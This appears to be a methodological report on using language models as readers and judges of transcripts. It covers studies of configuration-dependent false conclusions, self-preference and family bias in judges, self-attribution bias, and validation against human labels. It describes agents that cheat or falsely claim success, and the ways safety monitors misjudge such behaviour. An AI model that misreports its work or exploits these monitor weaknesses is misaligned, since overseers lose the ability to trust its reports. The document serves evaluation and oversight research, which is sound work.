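Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion caused by how a language model was configured, whether or not the researcher intended it. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models, from one-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

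The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels. They counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

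| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False difference, where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed difference, where human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed difference, where human labels show one | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rows above it, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. The best models were wrong about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, which is hardly better than labelling at random. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average, which is too imprecise to support a claim that one model cheats twice as often as another.

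The 31% depends on the mix of hypotheses, and it counts a conclusion as wrong even if the p-value only moves from 0.049 to 0.051, so it isn't the share of published findings that are wrong. Errors were most frequent near the significance threshold, where they approached 70%, but they remained common far from it. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. High accuracy offered limited protection. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions for half of the hypotheses. Close agreement among human coders didn't predict a low risk either.

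### Average risk and deliberate choice

Baumann and colleagues also asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying every configuration and reporting only one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed, at least one configuration produced a statistically significant difference. The researcher could also hide true differences in 98.1% of cases and reverse them in 68.3%. The paper attributes this to a handful of paraphrases, but that understates the search, because the researcher could also choose among 18 models, which gave 90 to 126 configurations per task. With only the seven best models, the 94.4% fell to 69.7%, which is still high given that few reviewers would question the use of those models.

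Yet the same study reports that prompt choice accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose two wordings each give a false difference for 25 of 100 hypotheses, with no overlap between the two sets. Both wordings are equally risky, so the choice between them explains none of the variance in risk. But someone who can pick whichever wording suits each hypothesis can produce a false difference for 50 of them.

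The figure of less than 1% covers only whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, not the differences between individual paraphrases. The analysis also accounts for labelling accuracy separately, so if a prompt helps by making the labels more accurate, that benefit is attributed to accuracy and not to the prompt. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variance. The result therefore gives little reason to neglect the prompt, and no reason to trust a finding obtained with only one prompt.

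### What human labels and corrections achieved

The team compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. The simplest, analysing 100 human labels alone, found a difference for about 10% of the hypotheses where none existed. When the analysis used the model's labels, with or without human labels added, that rate was 30% to 38%. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a language model.

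Two statistical corrections, confidence-driven inference and design-based supervised learning, use human labels to estimate and remove the effect of the model's errors. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled texts cut the overall risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

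The success of 100 human labels is less impressive than it looks, because a sample that small rarely shows a statistically significant difference. Suppose an evaluator reads 50 transcripts from each of two models, one of which cheats in 10% of runs and the other in 2%. The evaluator would expect to find five cases of cheating from the first model and one from the second, and that difference isn't significant. A hundred human labels can therefore prevent false claims about a rare behaviour, but they will seldom be enough to show a difference that really exists.

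### Newer models and agent transcripts

The 31% probably overstates the risk for a current model using a well-tested codebook on short texts. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and their answers were limited to 20 tokens, which left no room to reason first. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested the effect of step-by-step reasoning when GPT-4.1 coded 60 interviews with mathematics teachers. Reasoning raised kappa against the human labels from 0.49 to 0.60 with refined instructions, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the original ones.

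The study by Thomas and colleagues comes closest to a replication with newer models. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models and two tasks with no true effect. On the peer reviews, none of the five newest models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, reached the 3% that counted as a false result. On the other task, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, and choosing it at least 53% of the time counted as a false result. Four of the six models released after the team registered its plan reached that threshold with at least one configuration, but none reached the 59% needed for statistical significance with 100 diary pairs. This is better than expected from the older results, but a shift to 53% would be highly significant in a corpus of 5,000.

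Neither study used agent transcripts, which are much longer than tweets or reviews. In safety tests, the groups being compared are the tested models, which differ in style as well as behaviour, so a reading model has more opportunity to err differently on each. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does use agent-safety data, from AgentHarm. In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't have this fault, so the researchers switched to Opus. The percentages from social science shouldn't be applied to safety tests, but errors that differ between groups are at least as likely there.

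### A grid fixed in advance

An evaluator can find out how much a conclusion depends on the configuration by running many of them. For example, three reading models, four wordings of the codebook and two ways of splitting long transcripts give 24 configurations. The evaluator should fix this grid before seeing any results from the corpus, run every configuration on the same transcripts and publish all 24 results. Thomas and colleagues object to ordinary robustness checks because researchers choose which ones to run and report. Registering the grid removes the choice of what to report, but four nearly identical wordings would still make almost any result look robust, so it is better to have several people write the wordings independently from the same definition.

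The definition of "robust" also has to be fixed beforehand, as these invented results show. Each figure is A's flag rate minus B's, in percentage points, across the eight configurations of one reading model.

| Reading model | Lowest | Median | Highest | A above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | 8 of 8 |
| Y | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Z | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 2 of 8 |

A is above B in 18 of 24 configurations, and an evaluator who wanted to publish that result could decide afterwards that three quarters was enough. A stricter rule might require A to be above B in at least 22 configurations, with a median gap of at least half a point for every reading model. The claim that A is above B fails that test, and the evaluator should report that the answer depends on the reading model. The 24 results are not independent evidence, because they all concern the same transcripts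 and many share a reading model.

Some configurations may be bad, and one bad reading model can lead the evaluator to reject a sound conclusion. The evaluator can exclude them by setting in advance a minimum accuracy on separate transcripts with reference labels. Cost may also limit the grid, because running 24 configurations on 10,000 transcripts takes 240,000 readings. Running the grid on a random sample is cheaper, but with 500 transcripts from each tested model, the gap in the invented corpus would have a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too large when the gap is two points.

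Registration is weaker when the reading model already exists, because the evaluator could have tried the configurations before registering them. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the analysis before the reading model exists. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis with the first eligible model released. The registration should include the full prompt, the settings, the formula for the result, the treatment of invalid answers and the conditions for rejecting a model. In their data, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

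Most false results disappeared on the next model, including 73.9% for the peer reviews, 72.7% for the food diaries, and six of seven in the team's own registered test. On the food diaries, about a quarter of all valid combinations of model and configuration gave a false result, so roughly three quarters would have disappeared even if successive models had nothing in common. Searching for a favourable configuration on one model would therefore have given a researcher almost no advantage on the next. On the peer reviews, a false result recurred 26% of the time, against a base rate of about 12%, so searching still gave some advantage. Safety testers would also need to check the new reading model against reference labels before relying on it.

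### When reading models agree

Evaluators often combine several labels by majority vote instead of reporting the spread. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 code each interview ten times and took the most common answer. Agreement with the human labels rose from 76% to 78% with refined instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, but fell from 69% to 66% with the original instructions. Each change involves only a few of the 240 labels and may be due to chance, but refining the instructions clearly mattered more than repetition. The split of votes was still useful for finding unstable cases that a person should review.

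Voting among different reading models can remove errors that a single model would repeat, but only if the models err on different transcripts. In the invented corpus, the reading model wrongly flags 3% of A's 4,900 honest runs, or 147. If three reading models each had this error rate and erred independently, a majority would wrongly flag only about 13 runs. If all three mistook the same confident summaries for false claims, the majority would still wrongly flag all 147, and the unanimous votes would make the result look more reliable than a single model's.

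The LLM hacking study suggests that shared errors are common. Its seven best models gave a false difference about 27% of the time. At that rate, if the configurations had erred independently, just four would have produced at least one false difference for about 72% of the hypotheses. The actual 35 to 49 configurations did so for only 69.7%, so they must often have erred on the same hypotheses. Agreement among them is therefore much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

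When models label the same text differently, having them discuss it doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two AI coders labeled texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debated the cases on which they differed. Accuracy was higher where the debates were intense and remained unresolved. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat quick consensus as a sign of quality.

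Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, compared 46 models with human experts on 150 invented refugee statements about unmet needs. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders. But the models varied in how well they recognised implied needs, and Marston and colleagues warn that coders with the same limitations can agree closely and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write the statements, which may have made them easier for language models to code than real interviews. False claims of success are often implied too, for instance when an agent writes "everything is in order now" without having run the tests. If every reading model misses such phrases, the votes will be unanimous and no transcript will go to a person for review. The evaluator should therefore have people read a random sample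 of the unanimous cases as well as the disputed ones.

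## Bias of the reading model towards certain outputs and certain models

Errors that are equally common across all tested models distort the published rates, but on average they don't change the models' ranking. Errors that are more common in one group than in another, which statisticians call differential, can make models appear to differ when they don't, or reverse a real difference.

The invented corpus contains such errors. Of the reading model's 237 flags for A and 139 for B, 90 are correct for each model. The other 147 and 49 are false alarms, caused by false-positive rates of 3% for A and 1% for B, and they account for the whole gap of about two percentage points. In general,

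flag rate = Se × r + FPR × (1 − r)

where r is the true rate of the behaviour, Se the sensitivity and FPR the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 2% for both models, each would get 188 flags. That is nearly twice the true number, but nobody would conclude that A was worse.

Now suppose that B makes false claims in 4% of its runs, twice as often as A. With a false-positive rate of 2% for both, the reading model would flag 3.8% of A's runs and 5.5% of B's. This understates the difference but correctly ranks B as worse. With false-positive rates of 3% for A and 1% for B, it would flag 237 of A's runs and 228 of B's, so A would still look slightly worse.

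Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias. In the original example, ten times as many transcripts would leave the two-point gap in place and cut its standard error by about two thirds, so the wrong conclusion would look more certain. When the behaviour is rare, differences in the false-positive rate also affect the gap far more than differences in sensitivity. At a true rate of 2%, a difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the gap by 0.98 points, while the same difference in sensitivity changes it by 0.02. An evaluator who can check only one of these rates should check the false-positive rate, by measuring how often the reading model flags each tested model's honest runs.

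Most research on such bias concerns quality ratings, in which a model (usually called a judge) scores answers or picks the better of two. Safety tests mostly need behaviour labels, such as whether an agent cheated. A bias found in quality ratings may not appear in behaviour labels, and if it does, its size will differ.

### The dispute over self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other models' output of the same quality. It is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, even though the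 two judges' figures alone suggest that one of them slightly favored itself.

Chen and colleagues measure self-preference as the judge's verdict on its own answers minus the panel's verdict on the same answers. The measured bias was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The first figure may have little to do with self-preference. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time, so if the panel preferred those answers only 8% of the time, the measured bias would be 42 points.

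*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control that separates a judge's self-preference from its difficulty with a question. The method takes questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measures how likely the judge is to vote for that answer over a reference answer. It then repeats the measurement with another model's wrong or inferior answer in place of the judge's. If the judge votes for both equally often, it has trouble with the question. Self-preference is only the amount by which the judge votes for its own answer more often than for the substitute.

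They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. (The abstract describes the complementary 89.6% differently, but the body and conclusion agree on this reading.) In one of the four, a 2024 study of news summaries, the effect reversed. On one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 49% of the vote, 18 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries.

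Some judges differ greatly from the average, however. On MMLU exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers, though this rests on only 58 questions. Results like GPT-4's offset results like this one in the average, so a particular judge's figure can exceed 10.4%. The control may also remove some real bias if a judge favours related models' wrong answers as well as its own and some of the substitutes come from those models.

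*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested different judges on the same answers. Models from four families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, but never judged its own output. The table shows the share of comparisons each family's answers won, with contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Lift, in points | Judge's own family minus other families, in points |
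|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi each supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than other judges did. The last column gives the naive comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Judges' preference for their own family hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on quality, although their two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

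Familiarity is a plausible reason for the judges' bias towards answers from their own model family. On average, the judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave each token of an answer from another family. Controlling for this difference in the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect.

Both studies found that naive comparisons mislead and that some preference remains. Neither measures how large that preference is in current reading models, because the papers are from 2026 but most of the judges are models from 2024. Awuni and colleagues' judges were also unreliable, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Even if a judge favours related models by seven points when comparing two answers, a reading model won't necessarily flag seven points fewer of its relatives'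 runs. Good answers are often close in quality, so a slight preference can decide many comparisons. Most honest agent runs contain nothing that resembles the behaviour in question, so a slight preference would probably change fewer of those verdicts.

### Models that assess actions

The best evidence on behaviour labels comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). They had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and forwarded emails. They kept the action the same but changed where it appeared in the conversation. In one version, it was in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other, it was the model's own earlier turn, and a follow-up question asked for the rating.

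Models rated actions as safer and more correct when the rating took place in the same conversation as the action rather than in a new one. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in a file. In an office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 as a follow-up. For code patches whose correctness had been determined by tests, ratings in a new conversation separated good patches from bad with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it.

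The effect was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent for actions by other models or by people. Telling the model "you wrote this" didn't cause it. This is fairly reassuring for safety tests, because a scanner normally receives the transcript as material in a new conversation. But the effect is a strong reason not to measure cheating by asking a tested model at the end of its run whether it cheated. It also means that a test on stored transcripts will overstate how well a model monitors itself during a run. The experiment doesn't rule out ordinary self-preference in a new conversation, because Khullar and colleagues used new conversations as their baseline and measured the effect of presentation against it.

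*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, checked for self-preference by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relabel messages that GPT-4o-mini had already labelled for harm. The researchers reasoned that self-preference would make the two models agree more often on counsellors from OpenAI. They found no such pattern, with agreement of 60% for GPT-3.5 and 62% for Gemini 2.5. This reasoning is doubtful, because if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards OpenAI's models and Gemini were not, the two would disagree more about those models. A better test would compare how many messages each reading model flagged for each counsellor. The low agreement is a larger worry. It was between 46% and 57% for five of the eight counsellors, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses, so the measured harm must have depended heavily on which model read the messages.

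### Mistakes shared with similar models

A reading model can favour a tested model because both make the same mistakes, even if the reading model has no preference for the tested model's style. If both wrongly treat a certain test as enough to verify a repair, the reading model will accept the tested model's claim that the repair works.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by having nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

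To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues extend an older index called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. If two models are each right on 90 of 100 questions, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they share seven of their ten mistakes, both are right on 87 questions and both are wrong on seven, so c_obs is 0.94 and κ is 0.67. The extended version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

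All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers accounted for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65. The paper also reports that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Its models date from 2024 and earlier, so the trend may not have continued, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that two leading models from different developers err independently.

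A reading model from a different developer can still be related to the tested model, because developers often train models on text from other models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured "student" models trained on data linked to those judges, and that this bias was particularly hard to detect on subjective questions.

### Length, style and readiness to see harm

Early studies of language models as judges found that they preferred longer answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language-model judges' ratings of how verbose a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People presumably allow for answers that need to be long.

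In transcripts, length can cause false alarms without any preference for long text. Suppose that a reading model checks each message separately and wrongly flags one message in 5,000. It will then flag at least one message in an honest run of n messages with probability

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

This is 1% for 50 messages and 3% for 150. The false-positive rates in the invented corpus could therefore arise only because A's runs are three times as long as B's.

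Formatting can have a similar effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that a model may format its refusals differently from its compliant answers, so a judge that responds to format will score the two differently regardless of their content. A's confident closing summaries could affect a judge's scores in the same way.

Reading models may also overemphasize harmful content, as Clio's summaries of chats on several topics did. In a safety test, this would make a model with long, varied runs look worse than one with short runs, because each summary would center on the worst thing in the run, and a long, varied run contains more to pick from.

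An earlier stage of the pipeline can also bias the reading model towards suspicion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to tools checked whether an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, with or without a hint. But after a single false warning, presented as the result of an expert screening, it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and marked the run as failed. This is one illustrative case and doesn't show how often the effect occurs. Many pipelines nevertheless use a cheap model to flag transcripts and a stronger one to confirm them, and the stronger model should not be shown the first verdict. Text within the transcript can also influence the reading model.

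Judgements of intention are especially prone to such errors. An agent that writes "let me work around this check" before editing a configuration file may be cheating or doing ordinary engineering. A tested model that displays its reasoning will produce more such phrases than one whose developer hides it, so the reading model has more chances to flag it as cheating. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, differed from human raters particularly where meaning was not literal. It was rating the quality of other models' interpretations of interviews with teachers, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging intention in transcripts. A codebook can reduce the problem by using one label for what the agent did, such as whether it changed the scoring script, and a separate label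 for its motive.

### Checks that isolate the bias

The most direct way to check for favouritism is to have reading models from several developers each read all the transcripts. In this invented example, each reading model makes the other developer's system look worse.

| | A's runs flagged | B's runs flagged | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model from A's developer | 2.4% | 3.0% | −0.6 |
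| Reading model from B's developer | 3.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 |

The evaluator should compare the gaps, which differ by 1.6 points, rather than the two figures for A alone, because one reading model may be stricter overall. Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem because each of their judges had the same number of wins to distribute. The difference between the gaps can't show which reading model is biased, and it would not reveal a bias that both share, such as one against confident summaries.

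Hiding the tested model's identity can be easy, but it seems to do little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The researchers expected this bias to grow when they revealed who had written each answer, but it fell slightly, by about 8%, so the preference must come mostly from the text. In agent transcripts, hiding the model's identity is laborious, because names can appear in system messages, file paths and the agent's own remarks.

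Swapping model names is more informative than hiding them. The evaluator gives the reading model the same transcript twice, attributed once to A and once to B, and any systematic difference between the labels it assigns must come from the name. Results so far differ: *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels shift judges' scores in both directions, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship had very little effect on ratings of actions. Evaluators should therefore test their own configuration. If the reading model's labels don't change, the test rules out bias from the name but not from A's style, which is the same in both versions.

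An evaluator can use matched pairs to test whether style affects the labels, changing one feature of a transcript, leaving the rest alone and having the reading model label both versions. Chen and colleagues did something similar with quality ratings when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style. The measured self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

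For the invented corpus, the evaluator could take 500 of A's runs that people have confirmed as honest and rewrite the confident summaries in a plain tone. Suppose the reading model flags 15 of the originals but only five of the rewritten versions, with 11 runs losing their flag and one gaining it. If tone made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The rewriting must keep every factual claim, because changing "all tests pass" to "the work is finished" would change the behaviour as well as the tone.

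### AISI's regression for graders

*Skewed Score* offers a way to measure several of these effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from UK AISI, fit a regression that predicts each label from who gave it and which model produced the text. For a yes-or-no label, such a model can take this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M + β₃GM

Here p is the probability of a flag. G is 1 if the label comes from the reading model and 0 if it comes from a person. M is 1 for transcripts from A and 0 for those from B. (The paper mostly codes two-way variables as +1 and −1, which changes the size of the coefficients but not the fit.)

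- β₁ shows how much more readily the reading model flags B's transcripts than people do.
- β₂ is the difference between A and B according to the human labels.
- β₃ shows how much the reading model's extra readiness to flag differs between A and B.

If people had labelled all 10,000 transcripts in the invented corpus correctly, β₂ would be 0, because A and B both have a true rate of 2%. Using the reading model's labels instead multiplies the odds of a flag by 1.40 for B and by 2.44 for A. The factor for A is 1.74 times the factor for B, so β₃ is log 1.74, or 0.55. In a regression on the reading model's labels alone, the same 0.55 would appear as a difference between A and B.

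The method needs enough reference labels to be useful. With human labels for only 500 transcripts from each model, and about ten true cases in each set, β₂ would have a standard error of about 0.45, almost as large as the false effect. The framework is Bayesian, so it gives this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for each coefficient.

In the self-preference example in *Skewed Score*, two automatic graders and a human expert score answers from two models from 1 to 10. The paper estimates an average effect for each grader and each model, plus a separate parameter for every combination of grader and model. There are more parameters than combinations, so the prior assumptions partly determine how a difference is divided among the parameters. Comparing gaps, as in the table of two reading models above, avoids this ambiguity. All the data in the paper are simulated, so they illustrate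 the method well but provide no evidence of how biased real graders are.

An evaluator can add the transcript's length as another variable, to see whether the reading model flags long runs more readily than people do. Adjusting the comparison between A and B for length is riskier, because it could remove part of a real difference. For example, an agent that skips its tests will have shorter runs because it skipped them.

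### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a current case of self-rating. Anthropic notes in its post on the index that its own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate its AI research work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no use of AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

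A constant bias in the rating model can't explain the rise in reported AL4 work between February and August. The model reported only 1% in February, so its false-positive rate on those records can hardly have exceeded 1%. The same rate in August would account for less than one of the 26 percentage points.

A changing bias could explain part of it. Mint reports that the AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work in August, so at least 64% was at AL3, the level just below AL4. If the rating model put one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4, those errors alone would account for more than six points of the 26%. The records may also have changed. Agents that do more of the work probably write more of the documentation, and they may describe their own part in full while a manager's spoken directions go unrecorded. A Claude model would then be reading other Claude models' accounts of their own contributions,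 written in a familiar style. None of this shows that the 26% is too high, and it could be too low if people write up the agents' work as their own.

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access to data comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could have people and other developers' models rate the same random sample of records from February and August. They could also replace "Claude" with another model's name in half of the records, which should not change the ratings.

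## Checking labels against human judgement

Most checks of a reading model's labels, including checks for bias, compare them with human labels and treat the human labels as correct. A careless comparison can make a poor reading model look accurate, and even a careful comparison depends on how accurately people did the labelling.

### Setting up the comparison

The people who check the labels should use the same written codebook as the reading model. The codebook's definitions must be final before checking starts, because readers who revise a definition halfway through apply two standards. At least two people should label each transcript separately and record their labels before discussing them, because labels settled in discussion can't show how much two careful readers differ.

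The readers also shouldn't know the machine's label, since someone who sees a flag tends to look for a reason to confirm it. The sample should mix flagged and unflagged transcripts in random order, because readers can guess the label if every transcript was flagged. It also helps if the readers take no part in writing the prompt. Marston and colleagues' study of refugee statements came from KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform with its own AI coding feature, so the people who made the human reference labels took no part in developing the prompts.

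Meridian Labs suggests building a validation set by choosing good examples from existing transcripts and listing each with its expected answer. Such a list quickly exposes major faults in a prompt, but it doesn't give an error rate, because people tend to choose clear cases. An error rate requires random sampling, but a simple random sample is wasteful when the behaviour is rare. The reading model would have flagged only about nine of 200 random transcripts from model A in the invented corpus.

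The evaluator learns more by drawing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, but the results then need weighting. On average, those 200 would contain 38 true cases that the machine flagged and 0.2 that it missed, for an apparent sensitivity of over 99%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represents about 48 in the corpus, and each flagged one only 2.4. With these weights, the sensitivity is 90%.

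UK AISI's *Scanners* describes adjusting prompts and validating them against a labelled set as parts of the same stage of work. That stage needs one labelled set for revising the prompt and another, held-out set for measuring errors once the prompt is final. Suppose 20 wordings of a prompt are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 95% on 100 transcripts through luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy. Rewriting the codebook to fix errors found in a set similarly inflates the score on that set. The held-out transcripts should preferably come from tasks that weren't used to revise the prompt, because a prompt tuned to the peculiarities of one task would otherwise do well on both sets.

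A new reading model needs to be validated even if the prompt stays the same. The human labels remain usable, so this may only require running the new model on the held-out set. But if the evaluator chose that set using the old model's flags, it contains few of the transcripts that the old model left unflagged, and most of the new model's false alarms may be among those. In that case, people should also read a fresh sample of the transcripts that the new model flags.

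### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose that people read all 5,000 of A's transcripts and make no mistakes.

| | Person finds a false claim | Person finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags the transcript | 90 | 147 | 237 |
| Machine does not flag it | 10 | 4,753 | 4,763 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The language model's labels match the human labels on 4,843 transcripts, or 97%. This is lower than the 98% match that a model would get by never flagging anything.

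Cohen's kappa discounts such chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both labelled independently at their actual rates. For A's transcripts, p_e is 0.0474 × 0.02 + 0.9526 × 0.98 = 0.9345, so

κ = (0.9686 − 0.9345) / (1 − 0.9345) = 0.52

The machine that never flags anything would get a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If half of A's runs contained false claims, the reading model would have a kappa of 0.87 with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. Marston and colleagues note that kappa can be misleadingly low when one category dominates, and that some researchers prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. AC1 seems a worse choice for a safety test, because it is 0.97 for A's transcripts even though 147 of the reading model's 237 flags are false, a precision of 38%. Neither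 coefficient measures precision, so the evaluator should publish the four counts.

The counts should also be kept separate for each tested model. Kappa is 0.52 for A and 0.75 for B. Combining all 10,000 transcripts gives a kappa of 0.61, which hides the difference in false alarms that makes A look worse than B.

In its basic form, Cohen's kappa covers two labellers who both label every item, and it treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. As Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out, it allows for more than two labellers, missing labels and ordered categories. Its formula is

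α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected if the same labels fell on the transcripts at random. An evaluator needs alpha when, for example, five people share the reading and each transcript gets only two of them. It is also suitable for a scale such as "no, partial or critical refusal", because it can count a confusion between neighbouring categories as a smaller disagreement than one between the extremes. With two labellers, complete data and a yes-or-no label, the two coefficients hardly differ: alpha for A's transcripts is also 0.52.

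### Searching for missed cases

Estimating precision takes fairly little work, since people only have to read a sample of the flagged transcripts. Missed cases are much harder to find. A's ten missed cases are scattered among 4,763 unflagged transcripts, or about one in 476. If each transcript has 10,000 words and people read 250 words a minute, reading 476 of them takes more than 300 hours.

Suppose people read 200 random unflagged transcripts and find no false claim, which would happen about 65% of the time. If 1.5% of unflagged transcripts contained a false claim, a sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the reading model could have missed up to about 71 cases among the 4,763 unflagged transcripts. It found 90, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 100%. To lower the limit to 20 missed cases, people would have to read about 700 unflagged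 transcripts and find no false claim.

A targeted search finds missed cases faster. A program could list the unflagged runs in which the agent reported passing tests but no test command appears among its tool calls. Suppose it lists 300 runs, including all ten missed cases. The evaluator would find all ten by reading the 300, but wouldn't know that there are no others. Even if the evaluator then read 200 of the remaining 4,463 transcripts at random and found no missed cases, there could still be as many as about 66. A targeted search is therefore useful for improving the codebook, but it is a poor way to establish the sensitivity.

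Combining the human sample with the machine's labels to estimate the true rate is a separate problem, but every method for doing so depends on human labels good enough to correct the machine's.

### What a human label is worth

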